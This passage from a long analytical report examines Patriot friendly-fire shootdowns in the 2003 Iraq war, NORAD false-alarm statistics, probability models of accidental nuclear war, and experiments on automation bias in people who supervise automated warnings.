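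The board also concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. Waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile, so the Army taught crews not to wait. The British summary gives this crew about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals. The British figure is better supported, because the board had witness statements from both countries, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing to show how short such decisions can be.

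The two governments emphasized different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British defense minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and that the rules of engagement gave too little protection to an aircraft without a working IFF. The British account is more useful because some transponders will always fail, and a system that can classify a descending aircraft without a working transponder as a missile will eventually shoot at one.

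*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), an early account, suggested that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft entering Kuwait. The British board found that the aircraft had followed the published procedures for speed and height. The board's summary doesn't mention the zone, but it criticizes the planners, not the crew, for the routing.

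It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. The British summary describes a crew that decided to fire and then fired, which sounds like semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and that a person confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified track. If the Tornado shootdown was one of these incidents, the requirement for human approval was in force but did not prevent it.

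### The F-16

In the second incident, a Patriot radar was tracking an American F-16, and the aircraft fired on the battery. The Defense Science Board says the battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. Little else about the incident is public, and the board's published summary covers it in one sentence and reports no deaths.

News organizations disagreed about who was at fault in the F-16 incident. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) described a jet firing on a Patriot radar. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* called the F-18 the third known case of a Patriot failing to tell friend from enemy, apparently counting the F-16 among the other two. Patriot tracks everything in its search area, so tracking the F-16 was not a mistake, but the battery might also have misclassified it. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had traveled with a Patriot battery, found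 evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. That makes a misclassification plausible, but it is not evidence about this F-16.

### The F-18 and the launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept the launchers on standby and left the batteries in automatic mode. Semi-automatic mode would also have given them a chance to recheck a target before firing, but it would have slowed the response to ballistic missiles.

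In automatic mode, Patriot launches a missile when the software has a track that meets its criteria for engagement, a launcher is ready, and nobody has intervened. When launchers were always ready, the software's classification of a track triggered the launch. With launchers on standby, the software could still classify a track and decide to engage it, but the launch had to wait for a ready launcher. If a target was already waiting, the order to make launchers ready, which had previously only prepared them, would therefore fire a missile.

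To prepare the launchers without firing, the tactical director, the battalion officer who gave that order on April 2, would first have had to take the batteries out of automatic mode. Like semi-automatic mode, the precaution prevented firing as long as nobody acted. But in semi-automatic mode a person approves a shot at a particular target, whereas the order to the launchers concerned only their status. Commanders had probably improvised the precaution because the software gave them so few other ways to intervene.

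Accounts of what led to the order differ. CNA (2018), a research organization that analyzes military operations, describes two F-18s flying south after bombing Baghdad. An E-3C early warning aircraft was tracking them and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was tracking them as unknowns, and its tracks had not been matched with the E-3C's. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that one battery reported a missile to the command center, that seconds later another battery, closer to the front, reported one heading for itself and the unit it was defending, and that each report made the operators more confident in the other.

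The second report was much weaker confirmation than it appeared, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and an error that affected one could easily affect the other. The E-3C was a more independent source, but its information was not attached to the relevant track.

| Account | What Patriot was tracking | How the launch came about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central Command, in The Washington Post | The F-18, which two batteries and the command center took for a missile | The command center ordered the launch of two missiles |
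| CNA | The leading F-18, classified as a ballistic missile aimed at the defended area | An operator ordered the batteries into operating mode, and the system fired within seconds |
| Hawley | A false missile track caused by radar interference | The tactical director ordered launchers to ready, and the first available one fired |

CNA and Hawley agree that the launch was automatic, so the newspaper's version probably leaves out a step. They disagree about whether the track came from a real aircraft. In Hawley's version, the interceptor, a new type with its own seeker, searched for a ballistic missile, found none and hit the F-18 instead. Yet in 2007 Hawley had written simply that Patriot misclassified the F-18 as a ballistic missile.

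A false track would explain how software could mistake a jet for a much faster missile, which the other accounts leave open. The Post noted that Central Command's summary did not explain this. But the false track would also have had to lead the interceptor close to a real aircraft, which would be quite a coincidence unless radar returns from the F-18 had contributed to the track. The Defense Science Board wrote that the data on these incidents were often insufficient to establish exact causes, and this may be one of the cases it had in mind.

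If Patriot was tracking Lieutenant Nathan White's aircraft, a reliable IFF reply or a match with the E-3C's report might have corrected the classification and saved him. If the track was false, there was no aircraft to answer an IFF query. Someone would have had to notice that the supposed missile did not exist, or that a friendly aircraft was flying near the intercept point.

After this shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense. Getting permission for each shot often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to engage.

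### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success." The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements certainly succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Automation had done what the Army wanted against missiles, despite the mistaken shootdowns of aircraft. The missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, but they had short ranges, and Patriot had to hit them at high altitude because of fears that they carried chemical warheads.

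The board put IFF first among three shortfalls. It found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly," as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The Tornado shootdown fits this finding only in part. The British inquiry established that the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, so the failure was on the aircraft. The board also recommended protection that did not depend on a transponder, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

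It also found that the services did not have a shared air picture. The communication links and the ability to match tracks between different sensors were "simply not there," and a battery could be "very much alone," although people tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis ships and early warning aircraft routinely exchanged data and agreed on which track was which. In the Tornado shootdown, for example, the battery lacked a proper link to its own headquarters. In the F-18 shootdown, an early warning aircraft had the correct identification, but on a track that Patriot did not match with its own.

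The last shortfall was in Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. The system was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust it, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack. But in the Iraq war they faced only a few missiles among many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control over major actions. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reprints unclassified extracts from the full report, in which the board also calls for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises."

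Operators need time to exercise more control, and ballistic missiles leave them very little. The board expected future wars to combine missile and aircraft attacks, which would give crews the least time to think when they most needed it. Its public summary does not explain how operators could exercise the recommended control under those conditions.

### The Army Research Laboratory's assessment

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The question reached Hawley, whose team at the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and fall reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

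The human-factors studies traced the shootdowns to design choices made decades before the war. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and training and procedures did not cover it. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

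The culture of the Patriot units, which Hawley summarizes as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question," made matters worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticized training as "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard." Crews mastered the routines and could reasonably believe they were ready for combat. Personnel practices then put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion positions. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an Army information paper on the war, had already acknowledged that training problems might have contributed to friendly fire.

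The laboratory concluded that operators had become supervisors of a computer while the Army still trained them as if they ran the equipment themselves. It called the result automation bias. This reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Vane had complained of "absolute trust in automation" when he asked for the study, so the team started with a diagnosis. He also did not want another detailed analysis of the incidents, and the published reports do not reconstruct what each operator saw and thought. The reports show that the Army encouraged excessive trust, which the British board also found independently, but not how much the operators on duty trusted the system or what they would have done with better training and the same few seconds.

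Hawley was equally critical of his own field. In 2007 he reviewed about 20 years of work on Patriot under MANPRINT, the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it. Early assessments had concentrated on controls, displays and questionnaires, and later ones changed little even as the operator's job changed. When tests revealed problems with human performance, officials tended to label them training issues to fix later, then left most of them unfixed.

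### The dispute over blame

The Army's board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director in the F-18 case for not aborting the missile, rather than for the order to ready the launchers. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and the board thought he had enough evidence after the launch to do so.

Hawley called this hindsight bias. The crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do, in a climate that rewarded it. He doubted that the people who launched at the F-18 ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. Central Command's spokeswoman told the Post in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation seems to have had no effect. The pilot's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

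CNA gives more support to the Army's board. It attributes several errors to the operator, who did not examine the track before giving the order and had not been monitoring the available information, which included reports that the aircraft were friendly. CNA aims to show that having a person control the trigger does not guarantee a good decision, and it argues for more human judgment in earlier stages, before anyone is under pressure.

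McCarthy's thesis assigns no blame because its method starts from the premise that operator error is a product of the environment. The thesis is therefore not evidence that the operators were blameless.

Whether the reprimand was fair depends on what the tactical director could see between launch and impact, and that is not public. Even if he missed a chance to abort, he was trying to undo a launch he had not meant to order. Punishing him would not have changed the arrangement that turned his order into a launch. The commanders who put launchers on standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode had more time than he did to think through the consequences.

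### Patriot and Aegis compared

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a system with similar abilities, to argue that organizations can create automation bias through training and policy. Aegis can identify tracks automatically. It can alert its crew to a threat and leave the firing to them or, in a mode called Auto-Special, fire unless someone stops it. The Army made automatic engagement its default and taught crews to trust the system. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, even when the computer could do it, and warned them that the equipment might be wrong.

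Army crews accepted a false classification from Patriot in 2003, while the crew of Vincennes overlooked correct data from Aegis in 1988. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk. They slightly overstate what Aegis did when they write that it identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. Aegis displayed a climbing track and a civilian code, and the crew had to interpret them.

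The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of policy. Patriot's main targets in 2003 were ballistic missiles, which allow less time than an airliner flying toward a ship. A Patriot battery has two operators in a shelter, while a cruiser has a room full of people. Some of the Navy's skepticism may also have been a response to the Vincennes shootdown, since the evidence for it includes a training manual from 1991, three years later. Even the manual's skepticism is limited. It warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, but adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy," as a Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

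Hawley's 2007 report describes the Army's later trials of a larger coordination center for Patriot battalions, which would take firing decisions away from two people in a shelter. The center was similar in concept to the combat information center on the Navy's Aegis cruisers. In that room on Vincennes, crew members had convinced one another that an airliner was an F-14.

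## How often the systems erred: counts, base rates and probability models

Investigators studied the four cases because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases alone cannot show how often such systems err. Calculating an error rate requires counting both the errors and the occasions when one could have happened. NORAD recorded some of this data for a few years. For Patriot, the number of flights over Iraq provides a rough equivalent.

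### NORAD's conference counts

Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Some concerned harmless phenomena that a sensor had detected, and others concerned sensor changes that might cause unusual readings. Officers held another 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 because a detected object might threaten North America.

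*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, contains a longer series from the Air Force.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
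| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over seven years, officers evaluated 999 possible threats and held six threat assessment conferences. They never convened a missile attack conference. Hart and Goldwater give the causes of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980:

- **October 3, 1979:** a falling rocket body set off a radar's missile warning.
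- **November 9, 1979:** simulated attack data entered NORAD's live system.
- **March 15, 1980:** Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the predicted impact area for one of them was unusual.
- **June 3, 1980:** a faulty chip put false numbers into NORAD's messages.

The March alarm is the least known of the four. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that one missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. He dated the call to the evening of March 14, Washington time, and mentioned only two missiles. The conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that both would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then SAC had changed its readiness and the president's airborne command post had begun to roll. Odom thought the duty officers might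 have been able to avoid the conference but were prudent to call it.

In October and March, sensors detected real objects and the system misjudged where they were going, while the November and June alarms involved no real objects. Sensors produced thousands of routine events, but NORAD's own computers caused half of the most serious alarms in these two years. Marsh wrote that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of the six threat assessment conferences, which cannot be right for October or March. She did not give separate causes for the two 1978 conferences.

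The sixfold rise in possible threats between 1977 and 1983 does not show that the system was getting worse. Marsh attributed it to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs of Staff for calling a conference. Many of the 999 possible threats were presumably correct detections of Soviet test launches. Whether these count as false alarms depends on the definition, and Marsh criticized other modelers for counting them.

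The absence of threat assessment conferences after 1980 is also hard to interpret. Marsh explained that NORAD's commander would now probably not call one if the sensor site reported nothing. A fault like that of June 1980 could therefore have recurred in 1982 without appearing in the last column. Even for 1980, that column omits two of the three alarms from the faulty equipment, those of May 28 and June 6.

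Other errors do not appear in the series. NORAD kept no record of false data from its computers and communications equipment before June 1980, and its spokesmen estimated that such data occurred two or three times a year. The series also cannot show how often the systems would have missed a real attack, because none occurred. It ends in 1983, and *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that NORAD has chosen not to release false alarm rates since the mid-1980s. No comparable Soviet or Russian series is public.

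### Why almost every alarm is false

When real attacks are extremely rare, even an excellent detector will produce almost nothing but false alarms, so the share of alarms that are false is a poor measure of a warning system's quality. Every alarm the American system ever raised was false, but that alone does not show the system was useless.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

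P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

The vertical bar means "given." The illustrative sensor from the first section misses 5 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one hour out of a thousand. Suppose an attack begins in one hour out of a million, or about once a century. In a million hours the sensor will raise about 1,000 false alarms, and it has a 95 percent chance of catching the single attack. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore 0.95 ÷ 1,000.95, or about 1 in 1,050.

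A second sensor of the same quality changes this greatly if its errors are independent. By the earlier arithmetic, the pair will catch 90.25 percent of attacks and raise one joint false alarm in a million hours. When both report an attack, the probability that it is real is 0.9025 ÷ 1.9025, or 47 percent. If a third independent sensor also reported it, the probability would rise to 99.9 percent.

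Now suppose all the reports pass through one computer, and in one hour out of 100,000 it fails in a way that makes every sensor appear to report an attack. This failure is 100 times rarer than a false alarm from a single sensor.

| What reports an attack | Joint false alarms per million hours | Probability that the attack is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1,000 | 0.1 percent |
| Two independent sensors | 1 | 47 percent |
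| Three independent sensors | 0.001 | 99.9 percent |
| Two sensors through one computer | 11 | 8 percent |
| Three sensors through one computer | 10 | 8 percent |

When the sensors share a computer, adding a third sensor does almost nothing to reduce false alarms, because nearly all the remaining ones come from the computer. In June 1980, the command posts could partly get around this problem because they had direct feeds from the sensors.

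Officers should still respond to an alarm when the probability of attack is low. A 1 in 1,050 chance of attack is ample reason to start a bomber's engines, but nowhere near enough to justify launching missiles.

The base rate also changes with events. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack in any given hour to one in a thousand, an alarm from a single sensor would be real 49 percent of the time. Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, wrote that NORAD in effect gave intelligence about Soviet intentions the same weight as satellites or radar, and that any two of the three could justify a high-confidence assessment. He warned that in a crisis, intelligence and one false alarm could convince NORAD that an attack was under way.

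Bayes' rule supports taking an alarm more seriously when an attack is more likely. But intelligence about intentions cannot show that a missile has been launched, and if officials overestimate the danger, they will give too much weight to every alarm that follows. According to Blair, NORAD would also have treated an unexplained sensor outage in a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it, so an ordinary equipment failure could have counted as evidence.

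### Patriot's error rate

The base rate was also very low in Iraq, where there were nine hostile missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. The Defense Science Board counted up to 62 Patriot batteries from the United States and four other countries. It estimated that they had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a failure that was very unlikely in any one observation could cause a shootdown.

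Patriot fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents. How bad that looks depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | Mistaken engagements | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of one flight and one battery | 2 in 2.46 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Coalition flights | 2 in 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Days of operation, added up over 60 batteries | 2 in 1,800 | 1 in 900 |
| Engagements | 2 in 11 | 18 percent |

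The top row assumes that every battery could observe every flight once. Each battery actually covered only part of the airspace but could observe the same aircraft repeatedly, so the figure is a rough guide.

Accounts of the war also give an error rate of three in 12, or 25 percent. The higher figure includes the incident in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. That incident belongs in a count of friendly fire involving Patriot, but two in 11 is the better figure for Patriot's mistaken engagements because Patriot did not engage the F-16.

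The rate per flight and the rate per engagement are both calculated from the same two errors. A pilot deciding whether it is safe to fly home needs the rate per flight, and 1 in 20,500 may sound tolerable in a war. The rate per engagement is more useful to an officer who has just learned that a battery has fired, and it is high enough that the officer should suspect a mistake.

The rate per engagement depends as much on how many missiles Iraq fired as on how well Patriot performed. With the same two mistakes, the error rate would have been 2 percent if Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, and 100 percent if Iraq had fired none. The rate per flight is a better measure of how well the system distinguished friend from enemy, though it also depended on the aircraft's transponders and the routes planners assigned. To make only one mistake for every nine correct engagements,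 Patriot could have fired on no more than one of the 41,000 flights.

Two events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If mistakes happened independently and at a constant rate, a standard 95 percent interval would run from about 1 in 170,000 flights to 1 in 5,700, or from 2 to 52 percent of engagements. The real uncertainty is larger, because the batteries used the same software and commanders changed their procedures after the first shootdown.

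### Models of accidental nuclear war

Nuclear war by false alarm has never happened, so its frequency can only be estimated with a model. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman describes the usual approach, which engineers developed for nuclear reactors and spacecraft. Analysts break a catastrophe into a sequence of events, estimate how often each event happens, and combine the results. Hellman thinks this can help identify paths to war that people might otherwise overlook, but warns that it is hard to apply to nuclear deterrence.

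Marsh's model was one of the simplest. She compared two policies, both of which count as launch on warning in the sense used here. Under one, the president could launch after a report from a single type of sensor. Under the other, the president would wait for two-sensor confirmation. She took the rate of serious false alarms as one a year, from the six threat assessment conferences. (She divided by six years, although her table covers seven.)

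If the president acted on every such alarm, the single-sensor policy could therefore lead to accidental war after an average of one year. Marsh called one year a lower bound, because a false alarm would also have to last long enough to convince the president.

For the two-sensor policy, she calculated how often two false alarms would overlap. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a counterattack takes at least three minutes to carry out, so the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms occur independently at a rate of one a year, the chance of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. The average wait for such a pair is at least 19,467 years.

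Marsh concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident under this policy. But her calculation assumes that alarms are independent, which was not true of NORAD's computers. Two of the alarms in her data came from computer faults that displayed both submarine-launched and land-based missiles in a single false attack. Faults also cluster, as in 1980, when one piece of equipment produced three false alarms in ten days. If alarms arrived independently, once a year on average, the chance of another within three and a half days of the June 3 alarm would have been about 1 percent.

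A year later, in *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) also used NORAD's data but reached a much more alarming result. They considered a long crisis in which a country was ready to launch on warning, and concluded that there was about a 50 percent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during such a crisis.

Their concern was an alarm that officers could not resolve before leaders had to decide. Barrett and colleagues later used similar inputs, and with these the risk depends heavily on the time available. If officers need 3.5 minutes on average to resolve a possible threat, and the times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/3.5). American leaders acting on one type of sensor might have about 20 minutes to decide if the missiles seemed to come from the Soviet Union, but only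 about three if they seemed to come from a nearby submarine. The chance of running out of time is 0.3 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second.

At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would include about 21 conferences on possible threats. At least one unresolved alarm would be almost certain if all the conferences concerned submarines, but the chance would be only about 6 percent if they all concerned land-based missiles. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommended dismantling weapons with short flight times. Their 50 percent figure is the chance that leaders would face an unresolved alarm in a crisis. The chance that leaders would respond by starting a war is lower.

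Barrett and colleagues built the most detailed of these models, using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead to war. In the main branches, a serious false alarm must occur, officers must pass it up to the level of a missile attack conference, and a leader must decide to launch. The model multiplies the rate of false alarms by the probability of each later step, then adds up the branches for calm periods and crises in both countries. Another branch covers nuclear terrorism that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

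The paper took its false alarm rates from NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that they still applied, to Russia as well as the United States. It put the most likely rate of crises at one every 50 years. Since many inputs were uncertain, the model was run 10,000 times with values drawn from a range for each. The average result was a 2 percent chance of inadvertent nuclear war per year, and the median was 0.9 percent. The middle 90 percent of results ran from 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would never launch in response to a false alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

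A rough version of the calculation for calm periods shows how little evidence is behind these numbers. NORAD's six threat assessment conferences in seven years imply about 1.7 serious alarms a year for the two countries together, or about 63 over the 37 years the model covers. The model assumes that none reached the highest level. For an event that has not happened in *n* cases, its formula gives an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2), which here is 1/65. Multiplying this by 1.7 gives about 0.026 highest-level alarms a year. Barrett and colleagues knew of one case in which a leader had considered responding to such an alarm, in Russia in 1995, and the leader did not launch. That case is hard to reconcile with the assumption that no alarm had reached the highest level. With one case and no launch, the same formula gives a one in three chance that a leader would launch in response to such an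 alarm, which makes the annual probability of a launch about 0.9 percent.

Halving the number of false alarms would barely change the estimate, because each alarm would then seem more likely to reach the highest level. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this effect. The estimate mostly reflects 37 years without a war and a guess about what a leader would do. They had no cases from a crisis, so they treated every launch probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely in that situation.

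The history of the Soviet system suggests that the estimate is too high. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before launching, the Soviet share of the risk was much smaller than in the model. On the other hand, the model leaves out some routes to war, such as one country's alert setting off an alarm in the other. An earlier model by the mathematician Bernard Bereanu included that feedback, but Marsh objected that it treated launch decisions as automatic.

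The published estimates look further apart than they are, partly because they cover different periods and conditions. The highest-sounding comes from Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, which puts the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 percent. It includes wars that begin with a crisis or a conventional conflict as well as those caused by accidents. Converting the figures to annual rates makes them easier to compare:

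| Model | Published result | Approximate annual probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marsh, one type of sensor | Average wait of at least 1 year | No useful upper limit |
| Marsh, two-sensor confirmation | Average wait of at least 19,467 years | At most 0.005 percent |
| Wallace and colleagues | 50 percent in a long crisis | 1 percent, with one crisis every 50 years and a launch each time |
| Barrett and colleagues | 0.02 to 7 percent a year | 2 percent on average |
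| Lundgren | More than 50 percent in 66 years | More than 1 percent |

Several of these estimates are close to 1 percent a year, as was an earlier estimate by Hellman for nuclear war from all causes. The estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Barrett and colleagues took inputs from Marsh, from Hellman, and from Wallace and colleagues, and three of the models use the same few years of NORAD data.

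Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war are enough to reject an annual probability above 8 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This does not rule out any of their 90 percent range, so the historical record does not settle the matter either.

The model is more useful for comparing precautions, since an error in the assumed chance of launch affects both sides of the comparison. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, giving leaders more time, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. If leaders would launch only in a crisis, it would fall from 0.3 to 0.03 percent. Keeping both countries' forces at lower alert half the time, in a way the other side could not detect, would cut the risk by about half. These results assume that officers given more time would use it to find the error.

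## Experiments on people who supervise automated warnings

Giving officers more time reduces the risk only if they use it to find the error, and all four systems relied on people to do this. Officers at the American command posts caught the false alarm of 1979 and Petrov judged correctly in 1983, but the crew of Vincennes and the Patriot crews did not catch their errors. Psychologists have studied the problem in experiments, usually by giving students an automated aid set up to be wrong some of the time.

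### Following wrong prompts and missing unflagged events

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an *error of omission*, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Skitka measured both in work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

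Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six out of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

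| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" can be worked out from the other figures in its column.) Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions.

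The aid still improved the students' overall score. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where it was wrong. But the score counts every mistake equally. If the mistakes caused by the aid were each more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it prevented, the students would have been better off without it. In air defense, either kind of mistake could be more harmful, since following a wrong prompt can kill an allied crew and missing a missile can kill many more people.

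The students underestimated the aid: on average they thought it announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Students tended to make fewer errors if they thought the aid made more mistakes, and more errors if they felt it had taken over responsibility for the task. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" misdescribes many errors of this kind, and that the usual remedies of training and new procedures do not address all the causes. Skitka's results fit this argument. People can miss an unflagged event because nothing drew their attention to it, whatever they think of the aid.

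A second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. On average they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce. Working in pairs made no difference to either number, so having two operators in a Patriot shelter may not reduce such errors either. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each one helped significantly. An explicit lesson about the two kinds of error was the only remedy that helped. It reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of missed events.

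The second crew member in this experiment also had to do two-digit multiplication, to imitate a copilot's other duties, so a partner with nothing else to do might have helped more. But Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in a parallel NASA study of two-person crews of pilots. Reminders also failed in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, which Kahn and colleagues describe in their 2024 comparison of Patriot and Aegis. The driver was watching a movie and had ignored multiple alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

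A third study suggests why people follow wrong instructions. Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem that stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average, they had no preference for either source and tended to follow whichever was described as more reliable, though some consistently leaned toward the computer and others toward the gauges. The distance to the nearest airport made no difference, although a mistake far from an airport would be more dangerous.

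People weighed the two pieces of evidence fairly sensibly when they had both in front of them. In the simulated flights, participants probably never looked at the gauges. If so, a display that puts conflicting evidence where nobody can overlook it should help more than an instruction to check. On Vincennes, the altitude reading that contradicted the reported descent was easy to overlook.

### Monitoring automation that usually works

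Researchers use the word *complacency* for poor monitoring of automation that people have come to regard as reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. People detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They did worse when they had other work to do at the same time. The officers on Vincennes also had other work to do while monitoring.

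*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Making a machine more reliable may therefore weaken the human check on it.

Making the machine more reliable can still improve safety, even if its supervisor then catches a smaller share of its errors. In an invented example, a machine errs in one decision out of 100 and its supervisor catches 80 percent of the errors, so two errors per 1,000 decisions get through. If engineers make the machine ten times more reliable and the supervisor then catches only 20 percent, 0.8 errors per 1,000 get through. Uncaught errors fall by a factor of 2.5, rather than the factor of ten that a safety analysis would predict if it assumed the supervisor would still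 catch 80 percent.

The number of objects a person supervises also affects performance. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes an experiment in which operators supervised several Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators performed significantly worse, and were less aware of the situation, with 16 missiles than with eight or 12, at both a slow and a fast pace of events. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft, even when people gave only high-level instructions. The figure of 16 may not apply to Patriot, but Patriot crews in 2003 also had to keep track of many friendly aircraft.

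Someone who has only been watching also needs time to take over. According to Hawley and colleagues, operators who become supervisors commonly lose skills and situational awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Cummings and colleagues write that a Patriot crew in automatic mode has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision to fire. An operator who had lost track of the situation would have to reconstruct it in that time to have any basis for a veto.

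The most direct evidence from Patriot soldiers comes from interviews with 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019). The soldiers ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the most harmful. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, with an average of 6.9, and automation bias came second to last, at 3.0. The published averages leave out three of the soldiers.

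This may conflict less than it seems to with the Army Research Laboratory's diagnosis of the 2003 shootdowns. People have trouble noticing their own automation bias, and the soldiers disagreed about it more than about any other problem. The warrant officers, who are the technical specialists, were more worried about it than the others, although the samples were too small for Drzymala and colleagues to compare the groups statistically. The two problems are also connected, because an operator who does not know how Patriot classifies a track has little basis for doubting a classification.

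### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

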